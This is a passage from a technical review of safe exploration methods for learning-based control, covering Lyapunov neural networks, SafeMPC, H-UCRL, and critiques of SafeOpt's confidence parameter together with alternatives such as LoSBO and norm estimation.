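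The grid is a harder limit, because it grows with the number of state variables just as SafeOpt's list of settings grows with the number of parameters. A pendulum has two state variables, its angle and its speed, but a drone commonly has twelve. The researchers suggest a grid that is finer only where necessary. The method also needs an initial controller that is stable near the target. The researchers consider this a mild requirement because engineers' models are usually accurate there.

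### Fitting the Lyapunov function to the safe region

The Lyapunov function can also make the certified region needlessly small. A quadratic function has elliptical level sets. If the true region of attraction is long and bent, the largest ellipse that fits inside it leaves out much of the region, and the learner isn't allowed to use those states even though they are safe.

Richards, Berkenkamp and Krause (2018), in *The Lyapunov Neural Network*, used a neural network to learn the shape of the Lyapunov function v(x) = φ(x)ᵀφ(x), the squared length of the network's output φ(x). They built each layer so that only a zero input can give a zero output, which makes v zero at the target and positive everywhere else, whatever the network's weights. Training then only has to make v decrease over as large a region as possible.

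They treated this as a classification problem, in which the states inside the level set v ≤ c should be exactly the safe ones. Since nobody knows the true region in advance, the labels come from a region that grows in rounds:

1. Find the largest level set that passes the decrease condition on a grid.
2. Enlarge it by a fixed factor and simulate the system from states in the gap between the two sets.
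3. Label a state safe if the simulation ends inside the certified set, since the system will settle at the target from there.
4. Adjust the network to include the safe states and exclude the others, with a heavy penalty wherever v fails to decrease at a safe state, and return to step 1.

On a simulated pendulum with a fixed controller, the certified share of the true region rose towards 100% over 18 rounds, though not steadily. The final region was larger than those from a standard quadratic function and from a sixth-degree polynomial found by sum-of-squares programming. The comparison with the polynomial is less informative because sum-of-squares programming cannot handle the limit on the motor's torque, so Richards and colleagues computed the polynomial for a pendulum without that limit.

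Training may stall or even shrink the region, but a badly trained network doesn't compromise safety because step 1 checks every new function. The larger problem is that step 2 simulates states that have not yet been certified. In the experiment, the researchers could use the pendulum's true dynamics for this simulation. For a real robot, they propose using the GP's mean prediction instead, but they did not test that combination. The check in step 1 still needs a grid.

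### SafeMPC: always keep a plan that ends in safety

Koller, Berkenkamp and colleagues (2018), in *Learning-based Model Predictive Control for Safe Exploration*, avoided using a grid by computing a new path back to a safe region at every step. Their algorithm, SafeMPC, is a form of model predictive control (MPC), which plans several steps ahead, carries out the first and plans again. The engineer has to supply the safe region and a backup controller that keeps the system within its limits once it is in that region. For a self-driving car, the region could be slow driving near the middle of the lane.

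Planning several steps ahead is difficult because the second prediction starts from a state that is itself uncertain. SafeMPC encloses all the states the system might be in after one step in an ellipsoid, computes where the whole ellipsoid could go next, and encloses the result in another ellipsoid. For each component of the state, the model can be wrong by at most

β · σ + L_h · r² / 2 + L_g · r

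where σ is the GP's uncertainty at the centre of the current ellipsoid and r is the distance from the centre to its farthest point. L_h limits how fast the slope of the engineer's approximate model can change, and L_g limits how fast the unknown part of the dynamics can change. More data reduce σ, but the other two terms grow with the ellipsoid, so errors build up over a long plan. The planned actions include a correction for deviations from the plan, which keeps the ellipsoids smaller.

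A plan qualifies if every ellipsoid stays within the limits and the last one lies entirely inside the safe region. If the planner finds no new plan at some step, the system continues with the old one, which leads to the safe region, where the backup controller takes over. Koller and colleagues prove that this method keeps the system within its limits throughout a run of any length with probability at least 1 − δ.

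The first version of SafeMPC only explored, and *Learning-based Model Predictive Control for Safe Exploration and Reinforcement Learning* (Koller, Berkenkamp and colleagues, 2019) extended it to perform a task as well. The extended method makes two plans together, a long one for performance and a short one for safety, and forces both to begin with the same action. The paper gives an example where a simpler method fails, which is to let a learner choose freely and replace any unsafe action with the closest safe one. An agent stands at 0 on a number line and can move one step left, stay, or move one step right. The largest reward is at −1, which is unsafe, and a smaller one is at +1. With the simpler method, the learner chooses left, the closest safe action is to stay, and the agent stays at 0 forever. With SafeMPC, the agent moves right and gets the smaller reward.

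On a simulated pendulum, the researchers measured how much SafeMPC learned about the dynamics with safety plans of one to five steps. With one-step plans, it could go only one step beyond the safe region and soon learned little more. Four steps worked best. With five, the last ellipsoid was often too large to fit into the safe region, especially early on, when the model had little data.

In a second simulation, a cart had to carry an upright pole along a rail and stop shortly before the end. The comparison method, cautious MPC, limited the estimated probability of breaking a constraint but had no return plan. Each method had six runs of eight attempts. The costs in the table measure distance from the goal in the last attempt of each run and exclude crashes.

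| Steps in the performance plan | Crashes, cautious MPC | Crashes, SafeMPC | Cost, cautious MPC | Cost, SafeMPC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 87.5% | 0% | 282 | over 1,000 |
| 10 | 10.4% | 0% | 164 | 661 |
| 15 | 18.7% | 0% | 153 | 163 |

With 15 steps, the return plan prevented every crash and reduced performance slightly. SafeMPC was just as safe with shorter performance plans, but it did the task badly.

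The backup controllers made these tests easier than a real application. Koller and colleagues designed them from the true equations of the pendulum and the cart, which a learner would not have, and based the pendulum's safe region on its true region of attraction. In the 2018 paper they say that such a region and controller are hard to find for general systems, and suggest that methods for learning regions of attraction could help. The proof also assumes that the system has no random disturbances, and the experiments again used β = 2.

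### Exploring for reward without a safety limit

Berkenkamp also worked on optimistic exploration using the same confidence intervals. *Efficient Model-Based Reinforcement Learning through Optimistic Policy Search and Planning* (Curi, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2020) presents H-UCRL, an algorithm that plans for the best dynamics that the data allow, whereas safe methods prepare for the worst.

Many learning algorithms plan for the average outcome under their model and can get stuck. Suppose a pendulum starts out hanging down and earns a reward only when upright, and every use of the motor incurs a penalty. Small movements bring penalties and no reward, so an algorithm whose model of the dynamics is still very uncertain may settle on doing nothing. An optimistic planner assumes that a swing-up will work unless the data rule it out, so it tries one and either succeeds or gets data on why the attempt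 failed.

Searching through all plausible dynamics for the most favourable ones is intractable in general. Curi and colleagues simplified the search by writing every plausible model in the form

next state = mean(s, a) + β · σ(s, a) · η(s)

where s is the state, a is the action, and η is a list of numbers between −1 and 1, one for each component of the state. If the model predicts that a push will bring the pole to 10 degrees, with σ = 1.5 and β = 2, the planner may pick any result from 7 to 13 degrees. H-UCRL treats η as additional, imaginary controls and optimizes them together with the real ones, so ordinary planning software can solve the problem. The real system receives only the real action.

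The main theorem bounds the regret, the total reward lost compared with the best possible controller. For GP models with common kernels, regret grows more slowly than the number of episodes, so the average loss per episode tends to zero. But the bound contains β raised to the power of the number of steps in an episode, so it can be enormous for long episodes. In their main experiments, Curi and colleagues replaced the GPs with groups of five neural networks, which the GP result does not cover.

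Every method in the H-UCRL experiments solved the pendulum task when there was no penalty for using the motor, but only H-UCRL solved it at the highest penalty tested. H-UCRL also learned faster in Half-Cheetah, a simulated running task. It had no advantage on two robot-arm tasks whose rewards guide the arm smoothly to its goal. *Efficient Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Through Optimistic Thompson Sampling* (2024) compared its method with a simpler form of H-UCRL that draws random values of η and keeps the one with the highest reward. Choosing that value requires knowing the reward function, so the paper also tested a variant that learns it.

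H-UCRL maximizes reward without a safety constraint, so nothing in the algorithm discourages a crash unless the reward penalizes it. Koller and colleagues, including Berkenkamp and Krause, had cited optimistic exploration as an example of a strategy that can lead to unsafe behaviour. They also suggested a way to combine exploration with safety. SafeMPC's performance plan can use any exploration strategy, including an optimistic one, because the safety plan must still hold in the worst case.

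Carlos Luis's work with Berkenkamp at Bosch is also about exploration rather than safety. It concerns how uncertain an agent should be about its long-term reward when it is uncertain about the dynamics, and began with *Model-Based Uncertainty in Value Functions* (Luis, Bottero and colleagues, 2023). *Model-Based Epistemic Variance of Values for Risk-Aware Policy Optimization* (2023) gives a recursive equation for the variance of the predicted long-term reward, where an earlier equation gave only an upper bound. The equation adds up the uncertainty at each state along the agent's future path. An agent can use the variance to seek out states whose value it does not yet know, or to avoid them if it should be cautious. Avoiding uncertain rewards does not ensure that the agent respects a safety limit, since it can be quite certain of a high reward on a path that breaks the limit.

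## How SafeOpt became a standard comparison, and whether its guarantee holds in practice

Researchers tested StageOpt, GoOSE, GoSafeOpt and ISE-BO against SafeOpt, and they still use it as a baseline. In *Safe learning-based control via function-based uncertainty quantification*, Tokmak, Karvonen and colleagues (2026) call it "arguably the most popular safe [Bayesian optimization] algorithm".

SafeOpt probably became a standard comparison partly because it had few rivals for a long time. When Sui and colleagues published StageOpt in 2018, they knew of no other algorithm with similar guarantees for their problem. Berkenkamp had also shown in drone flights that SafeOpt could work on hardware, and he released an open-source package that made it easy to run. *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (Fiedler, Menn and colleagues, 2024) lists later uses of SafeOpt and its variants, including deep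 brain stimulation and a particle accelerator.

### What researchers run under the name SafeOpt

The name SafeOpt covers several algorithms, so a result against one version may not apply to another. Castell Blasco and Bouton (2026), in *Collaborative Safe Bayesian Optimization*, run Berkenkamp's SafeOpt-MC without a Lipschitz constant. Menn, Stenger and Trimpe (2026), in *Preferential Bayesian Optimization with Crash Feedback*, run the original version, which needs the constant, using code by Bottero and colleagues. For problems with more than three parameters, they switch to LineSafeOpt, the safe version of LineBO. Both papers set β to 2. Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces*, calculate β from a guessed RKHS norm and use that norm in place of the Lipschitz constant.

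Menn and colleagues use SafeOpt only as a baseline for CrashPBO, their method for tuning a robot from a person's judgements. The user says which of two trials was better and reports any crash, and the algorithm ranks every crashed trial below every successful one. They compared the two methods on random functions with one to eight inputs, where about half of all settings counted as crashes. SafeOpt seldom crashed when its GP had the correct kernel, but it found no better settings than random search. On four standard test functions, where the kernel was only a guess, SafeOpt crashed slightly more often than CrashPBO and sometimes never left its starting region.

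SafeOpt did worse than CrashPBO even though it received numerical scores and CrashPBO received only comparisons. But each run had ten trials per input, which is few for a method that uses some of them to expand the safe set. CrashPBO also crashed in about 11% of its trials across all the tests. That rate may be acceptable for a small robot that someone can pick up and restart, but not for a machine that a single crash would destroy.

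Castell Blasco and Bouton, of the telecommunications company Ericsson, built CoSBO on SafeOpt-MC and compared the two. CoSBO tunes a mobile network antenna while keeping enough users covered. Before the first trial, it adds ten data points from the most similar antenna elsewhere in the network to the GP, then runs SafeOpt-MC as usual. In 15 simulated networks, CoSBO found the best antenna tilt about seven trials sooner than SafeOpt-MC alone. On a live network, that could save a week, because each trial can take a day. The two methods performed about equally when tuning the width of the beam, or when the added data came from a dissimilar antenna.

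The borrowed data can also certify settings far from the known safe one. In one example, the data created three separate safe regions at the start. This speeds up the search, but safety then depends on how well the GP models the similarity between the two antennas.

There is much less evidence that SafeOpt is a standard baseline in safe reinforcement learning, where it serves more as a basis for other methods than as a competitor to them. In the Mars rover tests, researchers compared new methods with SafeMDP, SafeOpt's extension to environments with states. Tokmak and colleagues ran SafeOpt itself on six common reinforcement learning simulators, including a lunar lander and a running robot, but only after another algorithm had trained the controllers. They then changed the simulators, for example by adding wind, and let SafeOpt adjust between one and eight numbers that were added to the controller's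 actions. With six or eight numbers, SafeOpt barely explored because its grid was too coarse. A neural network controller usually has thousands of parameters, so SafeOpt could not train one from scratch.

### How often a constant β fails

The β in SafeOpt's safety proof is often too cautious to use, and it contains the information term γ, which is hard to calculate. Fiedler and colleagues write that, to their knowledge, every implementation of SafeOpt and its variants had used a rule of thumb instead. Berkenkamp's drone experiments and SafeMDP used a constant of 2, GoSafe used 3 and GoSafeOpt used 4, but the safety proof no longer applies with such constants.

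A β of 2 gives about 95% confidence at only a single setting, and only if the function is a random draw from the GP, because a normally distributed value lies within two standard deviations of its mean about that often. SafeOpt's theorem is about one fixed function, so the 95% figure does not apply to it.

Fiedler and colleagues tested how often the intervals fail by generating 100 random functions of one variable, each with an RKHS norm of 10, and drawing 10,000 noisy data sets from each. With β = 2 and the correct kernel, the function left its interval at one or more points in 27% of the data sets on average. The rate varied widely between functions, with a standard deviation of 39 percentage points.

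An interval can fail at a setting that SafeOpt would never test, so the researchers also ran the algorithm itself. They set the safety limit slightly below a function's average value and supplied a Lipschitz constant 10% above their estimate of the true one. They then ran SafeOpt 10,000 times from random safe seeds, and it broke the safety limit in 2,862 runs.

That was the worst of 100 functions. The average failure rate was 3.95%, so an engineer who ran SafeOpt a few times would probably see no violations. This may explain why the experiments on real robots went well. Fiedler and colleagues acknowledge those successes and accept that a constant β can be a useful rule of thumb. But they object that SafeOpt is meant for systems where even one violation is unacceptable, so users can't find out by trial whether β is large enough. They conclude that SafeOpt, as people use it, is cautious but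 does not guarantee safety.

The failure rates depend on the test functions. For a function with a norm of 10, a valid β is above 10, so a β of 2 was far too small. Functions that describe real robots may be much smoother, but an engineer would have to know their norm to be sure. The researchers also tested only the version with a Lipschitz constant, so their figures do not carry over directly to the variant that Berkenkamp used in flight. But that variant uses the same intervals without the Lipschitz constant as a second check, so there is little reason to expect it to be safer.

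### A valid β, and the norm it requires

The most direct remedy is to calculate a β that is valid. Fiedler and colleagues do this in Real-β-SafeOpt, which leaves the rest of the 2015 algorithm unchanged and uses

β = B + (R/√λ) · √( ln det(I + K/λ) + 2 ln(1/δ) )

where B is the upper bound for the RKHS norm, R limits the size of the noise, λ is the noise variance that the GP assumes, K holds the kernel values between the tried settings, I is the identity matrix and δ is the permitted chance of failure. The determinant takes the place of γ, and a computer can calculate it from the settings tried so far. With the true norm as B, the algorithm never broke the limit in any of the 10,000 runs on each of the 100 functions.

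This removes the problem of γ but not that of B. In these experiments, B contributes 10 to β and the second term adds at most about 1 over 20 trials, so nearly all of the caution comes from B, which the user has to supply.

The norm is large when the function changes sharply between settings that are similar under the kernel. For example, if the kernel value between two settings is 0.9, where 1 would mean that they always give the same result, a function that equals 1 at both settings has a norm of at least 1.03. A function that equals 1 at one and −1 at the other has a norm of at least 4.47.

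An engineer may know how far a motor can turn or how quickly a temperature can rise, but Fiedler and colleagues know of no way to turn such knowledge into an upper bound on the norm. Measurements do not provide one either. As in the example, they show only that the norm is *at least* a certain size, and the function may change more sharply where nobody has tested it. The norm also depends on the kernel. When the researchers gave the GP a length scale four times too long, which makes it expect a smoother function, Real-β-SafeOpt did break the limit. (The paper reports violations in 12.57% of all runs but in only 9.43% for the worst function, and these figures cannot both be right.)

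Choosing a very large B as a precaution can stop the search. *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe, 2025), a summary for control engineers, concludes that nobody can currently ensure that SafeOpt-type algorithms are safe in practice as long as their safety depends on this norm.

### LoSBO: safety from a Lipschitz constant alone

Berkenkamp had dropped SafeOpt's Lipschitz constant and kept the norm bound. Fiedler and colleagues do the reverse in LoSBO ("Lipschitz-only Safe Bayesian Optimization"), which keeps the Lipschitz constant and drops the norm. If a trial gives the measurement y, LoSBO certifies every setting at a distance d for which

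y − E − L · d ≥ h

where E is the largest possible measurement error, L the Lipschitz constant and h the safety limit. The true value at the tested setting is at least y − E, and it cannot fall faster than L. With y = 0.5, E = 0.05, L = 2 and h = 0, for example, everything within a distance of 0.225 is safe. If L and E are correct, this holds with certainty, whereas SafeOpt's guarantee holds only with high probability.

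LoSBO still uses a GP to choose which certified setting to test next, but not to decide which settings count as safe, so the user can change β or the kernel during a run without compromising safety. The table compares LoSBO with SafeOpt on the 100 functions, with 20 trials per run. Performance is the value of the setting that the algorithm considers best, on a scale from the safety limit (0%) to the function's maximum (100%).

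| Algorithm | Runs that never got started | Runs with a violation, average | Runs with a violation, worst function | Final performance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SafeOpt, β = 2 | 1.93% | 3.95% | 28.62% | 88.75% |
| SafeOpt, B = 2.5 (too low) | 3.16% | 0.86% | 13.38% | 88.76% |
| Real-β-SafeOpt, B = 10 (correct) | 30.40% | 0% | 0% | 82.45% |
| SafeOpt, B = 20 (too high) | 68.34% | 0% | 0% | 76.69% |
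| LoSBO | 0.018% | 0% | 0% | 90.90% |

LoSBO did better than SafeOpt even when SafeOpt had the correct norm, but the researchers had calculated the Lipschitz constant from the test functions. An engineer with a real machine would have to estimate it from physical knowledge or a detailed simulation rather than from trials, which would already have to be safe. The noise must also have a known maximum, which normally distributed noise lacks.

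LoSBO also lacks SafeOpt's second guarantee, that the algorithm will find the safely reachable optimum. Fiedler and colleagues suspect that LoSBO fails to explore properly on some unusual functions, though they didn't see this in their experiments.

Like SafeOpt, LoSBO needs a grid of candidate settings. A variant called LoS-GP-UCB can avoid the grid because LoSBO's safe set is just a collection of balls around the tested settings. The variant searches each ball for the highest upper confidence bound, using ordinary numerical optimization. On functions of one variable, it did slightly worse than LoSBO and better than Real-β-SafeOpt. The researchers also ran it on problems with up to ten inputs.

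### Estimating the norm from data

Tokmak and colleagues object that the Lipschitz constant is about as hard to find as the norm. They keep the norm and re-estimate it after every trial. Their algorithm generates 1,000 random functions that fit the measurements so far and calculates the norm of each. It discards the most extreme functions and uses the largest remaining norm as its bound. A neural network makes a second estimate, which can raise the bound but is not part of the proof. PACSBO, an earlier method published in 2024 by three of the same researchers, estimated the norm with a statistical guarantee but had no proof that the resulting search was safe.

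The new proof assumes that the norm of the true function comes from the same probability distribution as the norms of the random functions, so the user has to know in advance what kinds of functions are likely. SafeOpt's theorem covers any function whose norm is below the bound, however unusual. The new guarantee is also numerically weaker. With the settings in the experiments, the chance of a run without violations is at least 89%, and this figure holds only with 99% confidence.

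The estimate was too low for only two of the 200 random functions the researchers tested. The test was fairly easy, because they built those functions in much the same way as the algorithm builds its own.

They then compared the method with SafeOpt on a function with a norm of 5. When SafeOpt used a guess of 25 for the norm, it was too cautious to find the optimum, and with a guess of 1 it tested unsafe settings. SafeOpt had the same problems on the reinforcement learning simulators, where it crashed the lunar lander with a low guess. The new method improved the reward on all six simulators without a safety violation, and none of its 30 trials on a real pendulum was unsafe. Some of its advantage on the larger problems comes from searching small cubes around the tested settings, each with its own finer grid, rather than from the norm estimate.

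### Other kinds of noise, and intervals without a norm

SafeOpt's proofs also assume that measurement noise is equally strong at every setting and very rarely extreme. Radar sensors and network delays can produce extreme values more often, and on many machines the noise depends on the setting. In *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming*, Tokmak, Schön and Baumann (2025) instead assume that the user can simulate the noise. After each trial, their algorithm draws many samples of noise and uses the largest as a bound on the real error. It then calculates β from these bounds.

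The method still needs a known RKHS norm, which the researchers set to 1 in all their experiments. Because the bounds add up from trial to trial, β keeps growing, and the proof does not guarantee that the search will finish under every kind of noise.

In a test with strong, uneven noise, the new method stayed safe while SafeOpt's usual intervals led to a violation. But the researchers had assumed noise of about 0.00001 for the usual intervals, when the typical noise at a setting of 0.5 was about 0.1. The test shows what happens when someone badly underestimates the noise, but gives little evidence of how the usual intervals would perform with a sensible estimate.

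The 2026 method by Tokmak and colleagues needs neither a norm bound nor a Lipschitz constant. The user chooses a model of possible functions, and the algorithm samples functions from it and adjusts each one to fit the measurements. The lowest and highest values of these functions at each setting form the interval, and the rest of the algorithm closely follows SafeOpt. The functions may jump suddenly, as the performance of Berkenkamp's drone did when it began to crash.

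In exchange, the guarantee assumes that the true function behaves like another draw from the user's model, so it no longer covers the worst case. It also applies to each trial separately, and with the paper's settings, each trial has at least a 90% chance of being safe. If the risk were 10% and the trials were independent, only about one in eight sets of 20 trials would have no violations. On a real pendulum, all 20 trials stayed within the limits, so the risk there was probably much lower than the theorem allows.
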